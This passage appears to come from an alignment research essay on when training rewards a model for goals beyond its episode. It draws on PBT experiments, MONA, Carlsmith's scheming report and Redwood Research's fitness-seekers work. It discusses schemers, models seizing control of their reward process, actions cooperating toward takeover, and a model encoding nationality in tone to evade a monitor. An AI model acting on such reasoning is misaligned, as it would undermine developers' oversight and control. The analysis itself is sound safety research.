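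This happened even when PBT selected agents after every step. Krueger and colleagues give an example with five agents that all cooperate and earn 0. One agent switches to defecting and earns 0.5, so PBT replaces another agent with a copy of it. On the next step, the first defector earns −0.5 because it defected last time, while its copy earns 0.5. PBT then replaces the first defector with a copy of the second. If we continue the example with no other learning, both defectors earn −0.5 on the third step while the cooperators earn 0. Over the next few steps, PBT replaces both defectors with cooperators.

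Krueger and colleagues also replaced PBT with an outer layer of REINFORCE that maximized total reward over one or more steps. The agents again learned to cooperate, but only when the total covered more than one step. The gradient test can explain this result if we apply it to the outer layer, whose gradient weights include rewards from later steps. The test cannot explain PBT in the same way, because PBT copies or discards parameters without computing a gradient for any action.

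Selection can be weak if it happens only once. Carlsmith describes a toy example in which developers train 1,000 agents on 100 games of StarCraft each and keep the agent that does best in the final game. Selection would favor agents that sacrificed reward in earlier games to do better in the final one, but perhaps much less strongly than gradient descent would oppose this habit. Suppose ten agents have the habit and each is three times as likely to win as an agent without it. The chance that the winner has the habit is 30/(30 + 990), or about 3 percent. If each round of selection tripled the odds of the habit and nothing else changed, its share of the population would rise from 1 percent to about 71 percent after five rounds. This may be why frequent selection produced more cooperation in the experiments.

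Choosing between checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, works in a similar way. Suppose a developer saves checkpoints after 8, 10 and 12 weeks and releases the one from week 10 because it does best in a trial. This choice removes the updates from the last two weeks, but it cannot favor one update from the first eight weeks over another, because all three checkpoints contain those updates. Choosing between separate training runs can affect every update, but it keeps or discards each run's updates together, including ones that had nothing to do with the result.

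Selection can also extend beyond the end of training. Suppose a company trains several models from January 1 to July 1, tries them out in August and picks one on September 1. A consequence eight months after a January action could determine whether the update for that action survives, even though it came too late to affect the update. To include this effect, we should ask two questions with separate time limits. The first is the gradient test's question about the weight, and the second is whether changing the consequence would have changed the chance that the developer kept the update.

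Carlsmith mentions even looser forms of selection, such as researchers trying different algorithms and keeping those that work best. He thinks these are too weak compared with gradient descent to matter much for the probability of scheming. That seems reasonable for a single choice between a few algorithms, but the argument is weaker if developers repeatedly select models by the same long-term outcome.

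### Recommendations and swapped environments

Krueger and colleagues also tested selection in a simulated news service with ten types of users and ten types of articles. A small neural network predicted which article a user would click, and the service put the chosen article in the top position. Seeing an article made that type of user more interested in similar articles, and users became more or less likely to return depending on how much the top article interested them. The network could therefore become more accurate by predicting better or by making its users more predictable.

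The researchers ran 20 trials with 20 learners each, with and without PBT, which selected learners by accuracy every ten steps. PBT improved accuracy faster, but it also made the mix of users and their interests change faster, and interests changed more overall. More accurate recommendations might have caused some of this change by themselves, so the researchers compared learners with the same accuracy. PBT was associated with larger changes above 60 percent accuracy and smaller changes below it. This suggests that selection rewarded changes in the audience, though the researchers built those changes into the environment and the pattern held only for some settings.

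Their proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner cooperates, the next learner to use that copy gets the benefit, which makes the first learner look worse. When there are more learners than steps between selections, no learner returns to a copy before PBT compares the learners. Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without PBT in most versions of the dilemma, although agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time with ten learners and selection after every step. Swapping also eliminated the runs in which Q-learning cooperated most of the time.

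Swapping didn't noticeably reduce the changes in the news service when the researchers combined it with PBT. They suggest that swapping suits this environment poorly, because the copies develop different audiences and the best predictions for one may be wrong for another. Swapping seems most useful when developers can keep the copies similar and independent. A swapped learner can still benefit from its past actions if the copies share something, such as a server or a reward model that developers retrain during the run.

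### How to tell whether an algorithm is episodic

Researchers discussed the same difficulty on the AI Alignment Forum before the experiments appeared. In the post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (September 10, 2019), Wei Dai considered systems that answer questions and learn from a random sample of their answers. One remaining problem was that training might not produce a system that minimizes only its error on the current episode.

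In the comments, a user named Ofer proposed an algorithm that uses only the result of the current episode. The software keeps the model's parameters if the model achieves the episode's goal and replaces them with random ones if it fails. Over enough episodes, this tends to produce a model that succeeds in every future episode, if such a model exists. Suppose one model succeeds in 90 percent of episodes, while another prepares for later episodes and succeeds in 99 percent. The first lasts ten episodes on average and the second lasts a hundred, so the algorithm favors preparation even though it never adds up reward across episodes.

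Wei Dai replied that online gradient descent should behave differently, because its gradient leads away from parameters that increase the current loss to reduce a future one. Ofer agreed, but thought the argument might still apply to evolutionary algorithms. Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub, distinguished two ways a model could come to look beyond the episode. Methods such as PBT might explicitly reward it for doing so, or ordinary training might produce such a model because such models are simpler or easier to find. The PBT experiments support the first possibility but don't test the second.

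Wei Dai then asked for an algorithm, or instructions that a person could follow, to determine whether a learning algorithm is episodic. Paul Christiano doubted there was a mechanical way to do this. He suggested asking whether the learning algorithm is more likely to produce a policy if that policy's actions lead to high rewards in future episodes. For Ofer's algorithm, the answer is clearly yes, because any policy that lasts a long time must succeed repeatedly. Christiano said that for most common algorithms, researchers know that training at least roughly converges to maximizing reward per episode, and there is usually no optimization across episodes.

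The gradient test partly answers Wei Dai's request, since a developer can follow its steps by reading the code that computes the weights. Christiano's question also covers selection and Q-learning, but it is harder to answer because it requires predicting which policies training will produce. A developer could use the gradient test to find the direct routes and Christiano's question to look for others.

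### Evidence from language models

No one seems to have published a version of Krueger and colleagues' dilemma with a language model. The closest evidence comes from Farquhar and colleagues, whose language models learned two-step hacks under ordinary training but not under MONA, although the rewards were the same. Models under both methods tried such strategies during training, so the difference isn't simply that the MONA models never found them. This supports the prediction that a model trained with a policy gradient will not learn to prepare for rewards left out of the gradient's weight.

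However, both steps belonged to the same rollout, and the researchers didn't let one rollout affect the reward of another. The experiments therefore don't show whether old data, checkpoint selection or some other feature of a large training run could make a language model give up reward in one rollout to get more in another.

In the loan task, the researchers once accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so training rewarded the model for mentioning an applicant's nationality. The model still didn't mention nationality openly, and with ordinary training it still encoded nationality in its tone. Farquhar and colleagues think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began. Behavior that looks like a response to a reward may therefore have been present from the start, so an experiment needs a comparison without the incentive.

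Farquhar and colleagues also point out that when training looks several steps ahead, a reward just outside an early action's window can fall inside a later action's window and change what the model learns to do at that later step. That change can then affect rewards inside the early action's window. They expect this to be less dangerous than ordinary long-horizon training, but say its effects are hard to predict.

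### An experiment that developers could run

A developer could test a training setup by giving the model a choice between reward now and a larger reward later, and varying only whether the choice affects the later reward. In each rollout, the model would complete a short task and then choose between two options with neutral names. One adds 1 to its reward. The other adds nothing now but can add 10 to the reward of a rollout in the next batch. The model should not be able to see whether its own rollout has received the 10 points. The developer would then train models in three conditions:

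| Condition | Effect of choosing the later reward | Expected result if no hidden route exists |
|---|---|---|
| Linked | Adds 10 to a rollout in the next batch | The model learns to take 1 now |
| Unlinked | None, but rollouts receive 10 at random, equally often | The model learns to take 1 now |
| Credited | Adds 10 to a rollout in the next batch, and the software counts it toward the choice | The model learns to choose the later reward |

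The main result is the difference between the linked and unlinked conditions in how often the model chooses the later reward. The credited condition checks whether the model can learn to trade an earlier reward for a later one. If it can't, the developer can conclude very little from a low rate in the linked condition.

The unlinked bonuses should be random instead of copied from a linked run. If both models became less willing to trade during training, they would make similar choices at similar times, so copied bonuses would be more common when the unlinked model was choosing the later reward. This could recreate the correlation that misled Q-learning. The later reward should also go to a different batch, because under GRPO a bonus for another sample in the same group would lower the weight on the model's own choice.

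The starting point could affect the result, as it did for Q-learning, so the developer should start different runs with models that choose the later reward rarely, about half the time or often. A model that starts at 80 percent and stays there in both the linked and unlinked conditions may have learned little. If it stays at 80 percent only in the linked condition, some route is probably carrying the later reward back.

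The number of separate training runs matters more than the number of rollouts in each. If a third of runs would learn to trade, as in the Q-learning experiment, a developer who tried only five would miss the behavior about 13 percent of the time. With ten runs, that falls to about 2 percent. Reporting only an average could also hide the effect, since a trade rate of 30 percent might mean that every model trades occasionally or that a few trade almost all the time.

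Increasing the later reward would make the test more sensitive to the Q-learning mechanism. With a later reward of 10 points, the chance that the previous choice was also to trade has to be more than 0.1 higher when the model trades than when it doesn't. With 100 points, a difference of more than 0.01 is enough. The developer should use bonuses of the same size in the unlinked condition, because larger random bonuses also make training noisier.

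If the linked models trade more often, the developer can look for the cause by removing one feature at a time, such as reused rollouts, a critic that learns between passes, or selection among runs. The test also needs to cover the delay the developer is concerned about. A test that passes reward to the next batch cannot detect the effect of choosing a checkpoint a month later, so a developer who chooses checkpoints that way would need to include that step in the experiment and measure the trade rate in the chosen models.

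## What the test can and cannot say about a model's goals

If a developer has read the code, run the experiment and found no way for a later outcome to change an action's weight, then the outcome is beyond the episode under the gradient test. But training may still have pushed the model toward wanting that outcome.

Carlsmith makes roughly this inference. The reason he finds most salient for why we might not expect beyond-episode goals to arise by themselves is that, by definition, the gradients do not directly pressure the model to have such goals, and they punish such goals whenever they lead the model to give up reward on the episode. He imagines a model that has five minutes to work on a math problem and wants somebody to solve it eventually. The model might calculate that a passionate letter urging the world to solve the problem within the next century is more likely to succeed than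 its own five minutes of work. If it writes the letter, it loses the reward for solving the problem, and training makes letter-writing less likely.

The letter illustrates part (b), which describes how training responds to behavior. Part (a) is harder to defend because it requires inferring what a gradient favors from what affects it.

### The objection to "by definition"

A commenter on Carlsmith's post argues that this move is a mistake. Knowing from the setup which events do the incentivizing doesn't tell us, by definition, what they incentivize. The commenter would rather call the episode "incentivizing" than "incentivized". On this view, we should expect training to favor caring about the episode, but we shouldn't assume that it favors nothing else.

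The commenter's main example is a developer who deliberately trains a model to care about what happens after some time t. The developer could reward behavior that suggests this concern. With extremely good interpretability tools, which read a network's internal computations, the developer could also reward the internal patterns that make up the concern. Nothing that happens after t affects these rewards, so everything after t is beyond-episode. But the developer designed the training to make the model care about those later events, and the commenter considers a definition misleading, or simply broken, if it implies that such training doesn't directly pressure the model to care about them.

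The commenter argues that directness mostly reflects which incentives are obvious to us. Keeping x small also keeps x² small, whichever of the two we think we are controlling. Likewise, if high reward on the episode makes a beyond-episode goal more likely, selecting for high reward creates pressure toward that goal, even if high reward doesn't guarantee it. The commenter is less sure how often training favors beyond-episode goals over within-episode ones for reasons other than their being simpler or more common.

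Carlsmith had already conceded part of this, since he grants that a goal he calls beyond-episode may earn more reward than a shorter-term one. He claims more narrowly that if wanting coins within ten minutes earns the same reward as wanting them over all time, a model could ignore everything after ten minutes without gradient descent pushing it to change. In a footnote, he considers a developer who is very good at telling whether a model is really optimizing for long-term profit and rewards it accordingly. He thinks it may be right to say that this training specifies long-term profit as the goal, even though the profit arrives after the episode. Given these concessions, part (a) means only that later outcomes don't themselves influence the gradients.

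Carlsmith doesn't seem to have replied to the comment. *All of Joe Carlsmith's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his comments on the Alignment Forum, includes replies to other criticisms of the report, such as the argument that training would penalize the extra reasoning that scheming requires, but none to this one.

### What the gradient responds to

We can settle some of this dispute by writing down the push on a goal instead of an action. Let c be a parameter that controls how much the model cares about coins that arrive after minute 10. The average push on c is

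Σₐ E[w | a] · ∂π(a | s)/∂c

In the earlier example with the ten-minute window, the model chooses between grabbing 5 coins at once and investing, which pays 3 coins at minute 8 and 20 at minute 15. With two actions, the push becomes

(w_invest − w_grab) × ∂p/∂c

where p is the probability of investing. A model that cares more about late coins invests more often, so ∂p/∂c is positive. The sign of the push then depends on the two weights:

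| Payoff at minute 8 | Weight on investing | Weight on grabbing | Effect on concern for late coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 5 | Weakens it |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | None |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | Strengthens it |

The 20 coins at minute 15 are beyond-episode in all three rows, yet in the last row training makes the model care more about them. The commenter is therefore right that a beyond-episode verdict doesn't rule out pressure toward a beyond-episode goal.

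Carlsmith's distinction still describes something real. The late coins affect the pressure only through the model's expectations, which determine how much caring about late coins changes its choices. If thieves took the money at minute 11 and the model never found out, every update would be the same. The pressure in the last row also isn't specific to caring about late coins. It would equally strengthen a habit of investing, or a liking for whatever arrives at minute 8.

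"Robust correlation" is also too loose a standard, because the derivative describes a small change to the current model. Models that want coins over all time might earn more reward than other models, but the gradient pushes toward them only if making this model slightly more like them raises its reward. Carlsmith considers a model that understands its training and wants to satisfy its curiosity within the episode. Suppose that goal earns less than the maximum reward, which a schemer would earn. Extending the model's curiosity a little further into the future might not turn it into a schemer, particularly if it still couldn't escape retraining in that slightly longer period. He compares this to trying to turn a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family into someone devoted to the far future by making tiny changes to his synapses.

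He doesn't rule out such a path. A network has an enormous number of parameters, and he thinks we have poor intuitions about what small improvements can reach in such a space. People have wrongly supposed, for example, that eyes could not evolve. It is also easier to see how gradient descent could strengthen scheming a little at a time once some part of a model has begun to scheme for other reasons.

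The commenter does not treat the interpretability example carefully enough. Suppose a tool reads the model's internal state just before the model acts, and the software adds 2 to the reward if the tool finds concern for the far future. The model gets those 2 points whichever action it then picks, so they cancel out of the average update, and a simple policy gradient would not train the concern at all.

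A developer can get around this in two ways. If the model writes out its reasoning before the tool takes its reading, the words it samples change its later internal state, and training can reinforce the words that lead to a high reading. The developer can also compute directly how each parameter affects the reading and adjust the parameters to raise it. The second method is probably closest to what the commenter has in mind. The gradient test doesn't apply to it because the resulting gradient doesn't belong to any action.

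If the test places an outcome beyond the episode, that is evidence that a different outcome would not have changed how training adjusted the action, but not that training favored models that are indifferent to the outcome.

### When training opposes a longer-term goal

Part (b) of Carlsmith's inference doesn't depend on what "directly" means. If a goal leads a model to choose actions with lower expected weights, training makes it choose them less often. Carlsmith suggests using this effect deliberately before a model has situational awareness. Developers can offer the model a chance to give up coins now for more coins later, and train it not to accept.

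The gradient test can help developers plan this kind of training. Suppose the model can keep 5 coins today or exchange them for 50 tomorrow. If the software counts only today's coins, the weight is 5 for refusing and 0 for accepting, so training discourages the exchange. If the software waits a day and includes tomorrow's coins, the weight on accepting is 50, so training encourages the exchange that the developers wanted to prevent.

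Training pushes against a goal only to the extent that the goal reduces reward, and some goals reduce it very little. A model that never has the chance to trade present coins for future ones can have both as goals without losing reward. Even then, it may waste some effort on outcomes that don't affect its reward, which would lead training to push against the goal. But there may be some slack, Carlsmith's term for how far a model can fall short of the maximum reward without training correcting it.

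Situational awareness makes the result of such training harder to interpret. A model whose goal is to get as many coins as possible over all time may predict that accepting the exchange would lead developers to change that goal. It then has a reason to refuse, and its refusal looks the same as that of a model whose goal concerns only today.

We also shouldn't assume that goals have time limits unless training removes them. As Carlsmith points out, "solve the math problem I've been given" is a natural goal for a model to learn, and it includes no deadline. A model given five minutes to work may still care about the answer afterwards. A goal can also stay within the episode without referring to time. For example, a model might care only that its answer is honest, and not about what the answer leads to.

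If a model does learn a time limit, the limit may be in simulated steps, words or clicks, whereas the gradient test uses calendar time. Carlsmith's example is a personal assistant that learns to finish each task within 100 clicks. Suppose that takes five minutes in training, so the developer finds a five-minute episode. In deployment, a user might leave for a week halfway through, and the same 100 clicks would take more than a week. A goal limited to 100 clicks would then be within-episode in training but extend far past five minutes in deployment. Carlsmith thinks this uncertainty about units makes beyond-episode goals more likely, because a within-episode goal has to stay within some amount of calendar time.

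Longer episodes don't remove the problem, and Carlsmith suspects they make beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely. His most concrete reason is that the model would get more practice reasoning about distant consequences, so less would have to change for it to become a schemer.

Short episodes with long-range ratings have a further weakness. A rater might correctly judge that an agent's work will make the company successful in three years but miss that the work will also harm other people. A reward based on actual results after three years could distinguish an agent that wants honest success from one that wants success by any means, but the rater might score both the same. Both goals are beyond-episode, so the gradient test can't show the developer which one the ratings favor.

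### Episodes as actions that share a reward

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* defines an episode differently, as "a set of actions that share reward with the current action". This definition groups actions, whereas the gradient test sorts the consequences of one action. Under either definition, an episode can be shorter or longer than a transcript, but what belongs in it can depend on which definition is used.

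Confessions are one of the post's examples. *Sam Marks's Shortform* lists several recent papers on training models to report honestly on themselves, including one from OpenAI about confessions. Suppose a coding agent earns 1 for passing its tests with a hack, and the developer then asks whether it cheated. An honest answer earns 1, a false one earns 0, and the software applies this second reward only to the words of the answer. Redwood Research would treat the hack and the answer as separate episodes. Under the gradient test, the answer is also beyond-episode for the hack, because the weight on the hack is 1 whatever the agent says.

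This changes if the developer uses an admission to cancel the reward for the hack before the software computes the update. The answer still has its own reward, but an admission now lowers the weight on the hack from 1 to 0, so the admission is within-episode for the hack. Training would then favor hacks that the agent later fails to admit, perhaps because it wrote them in a way it doesn't recognize as cheating when asked. A developer who knew only that the answer had its own reward could miss this.

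The post also mentions several transcripts that together determine one reward. Suppose four copies of a model each write one part of a program in separate sandboxes, and each receives a reward of 1 if the combined program builds. All their actions share a reward, so they form a single episode under Redwood Research's definition. For an action in the first transcript, the gradient test counts the build as within-episode. It does not count a bug in the third transcript, because the action did not cause the bug, even though the bug reduces the weight from 1 to 0. If the copies could leave each other notes, and the action was writing a misleading note that caused the bug, the test would count the bug too.

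Under GRPO, sibling rollouts have separate rewards, so they don't belong to the same episode in Redwood Research's sense. But if an agent's action makes a sibling fail, the failure raises the weight on that action. This is why the post lists zero-sum reward seekers as a possible result.

When rewards arrive at several steps, grouping by shared reward may not divide a run into separate episodes. Suppose the software credits each action with the next two rewards:

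| Action | Rewards that determine its weight |
|---|---|
| 1 | r₁ + r₂ |
| 2 | r₂ + r₃ |
| 3 | r₃ + r₄ |

Action 2 shares a reward with action 1 and another with action 3, but actions 1 and 3 share none. The definition still gives a set for each action, because it starts from "the current action", but the sets overlap. The gradient test works in this case because it doesn't require two actions to have the same episode.

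The definitions are useful for different purposes. To predict what training reinforces, we need to know which consequences change an action's weight and in which direction. To predict how a model that already seeks reward will behave, it also helps to know which of its other actions unconditionally work toward the same thing as a given action. Redwood Research calls these the action's "terminal allies".

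### Return-on-the-action seekers

A reward-on-the-episode seeker aims for a high reward for the whole episode, so all its actions in the episode serve the same goal. A return-on-the-action seeker, as Redwood Research uses the term, aims only for a high return for the action it is taking now, so each action serves only its own return.

In standard training for language models, a single reward arrives at the end. Every action then has the same return, apart from any discounting, so the two kinds of model behave identically and training can't distinguish them. With rewards at several steps, their behavior can differ. Suppose that in the example with four rewards, the model at step 2 can either take a reward of 3 immediately or wait and receive 5 at step 3. The return on action 2 is higher if the model waits. But action 1 gets credit for r₂ and not for r₃, so its return is higher if the model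 takes the 3. A return-on-the-action seeker at step 1 would therefore prevent itself from waiting at step 2 if it could.

The post notes that ordinary discounting doesn't create this conflict. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the 3 and the 5 are worth 2.7 and 4.05 at step 1, and 3 and 4.5 at step 2, so waiting is better at both steps.

Redwood Research argues that when return and total reward differ, training favors models that seek return, because return determines how much training reinforces each action. PPO's clipping could unintentionally have a similar effect by making the incentives for actions in the same episode differ slightly. Redwood Research considers return-on-the-action seeking somewhat less plausible if each action is a single token, since the model can do little computation for each one.

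Developers might also create a return-on-the-action seeker on purpose. MONA gives each action its own approval, which encourages the model to attend to the return on that action. For deployment, a developer could set the approval close to zero and explain this to the model, perhaps with a little extra training. Every action's return would then equal the final reward, so the model should do ordinary work as well as a reward-on-the-episode seeker would. But MONA may instead produce a mixture of other motives, and no experiment seems to have tested whether it produces return-on-the-action seekers.

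This idea is attractive because a model can do less damage in one action than in many. A reward-on-the-episode seeker can gain reward by taking over only if it has enough actions before the reward arrives or cooperates across episodes. A model that gets its reward after building one training environment probably doesn't have time to take over, but one that regards its whole deployment as a single episode might. Carlsmith makes the same point about month-long episodes, which give a reward-on-the-episode seeker a reason to support any attempt to seize control of the reward process that would bring it reward within the month.

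Cooperation between actions could make these limits less reassuring. A return-on-the-action seeker might need a thousand actions to gain control of its reward system. The model could then assign all the reward to its last actions, so it might have no reason to work toward control in the earlier ones. It would also risk getting caught with each early action, and could avoid that risk by leaving the work to other actions. But once the model controlled the reward system, it would give up almost nothing by rewarding the earlier actions, and even a slight inclination to do so might make cooperation worthwhile. Redwood Research therefore places little weight on the difficulty of cooperating.

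The gradient test can estimate how much time a reward seeker had in training, but in deployment the model acts on its own view of how long its episode is. It may never receive another update, or it may behave as though it were still in training. If it was trained on five-minute tasks and then gets a month-long job, the code that computed its training weights doesn't determine which horizon it will use.

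### Between reward and later influence

The behavioral selection model, which Redwood Research uses to compare such motives, helps explain why a model can want something beyond the episode even though nothing beyond the episode affects its gradients. It treats training as a process that selects among cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the model that influence its actions. A pattern spreads if it leads to actions that give it more influence over the deployed model. For a coding agent, a simplified version of the causal chain is:

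action → passing tests → reward → return → gradient → influence in deployment → long-term power

The gradient test starts at the credit weight, between return and gradient, and looks to the left for consequences that affect it. Anything to the right comes too late to affect it, unless the software later trains on the same action again. A model's motive, however, can aim at any point in the chain:

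| What the model wants | Gradient test | Redwood Research's category |
|---|---|---|
| Passing tests | Within-episode | One of a mixture of narrow motives |
| High reward | Within-episode | Fitness-seeker |
| Influence in deployment | Beyond-episode | Fitness-seeker |
| Power decades later | Beyond-episode | Schemer |

The third row shows that the two classifications have different main dividing lines. A model that wants influence in deployment for its own sake has a beyond-episode goal, and it might count as a schemer under Carlsmith's definition if that influence counts as power. Redwood Research separates this model from schemers mainly because the model cares about a shorter period, such as the length of a deployment, but warns that its goals could become longer-term.

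All four motives can lead to the same rewards in training. A model that wants power decades later needs influence in deployment, which it will get only if training reinforces its current behavior, so it has a reason to pass the tests. The gradient then strengthens whatever produced that behavior, which may include the desire for power. Unlike in the commenter's example, nobody has to design a reward for signs of long-term concern, because the model itself works out that high reward now will help it later.

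Redwood Research gives one reason to expect this connection to weaken. A schemer has to remember that it wants influence only as a means to something else, and that it should stop seeking influence when another strategy would work better. If this reasoning never changes what the model does in training, the reasoning may fade, leaving a model that seeks reward or influence for its own sake. This argument is about which of several equally rewarded motives a network is likely to keep, so the gradient test can't confirm or refute it.

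Distinguishing these motives requires a situation in which they would lead to different actions. The post describes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model full control of its weights and training process inside an isolated container. A reward-on-the-episode seeker should set its own reward to the maximum, even if it knows that the developers may then decide not to deploy it. A model that wants influence in deployment should decline, as should most schemers. The test works only if the model believes the offer, and many models might reasonably suspect that developers would interrupt them and train against what they did. If developers do train against the results, a reward seeker may learn not to trust such offers, and the test would no longer detect it.
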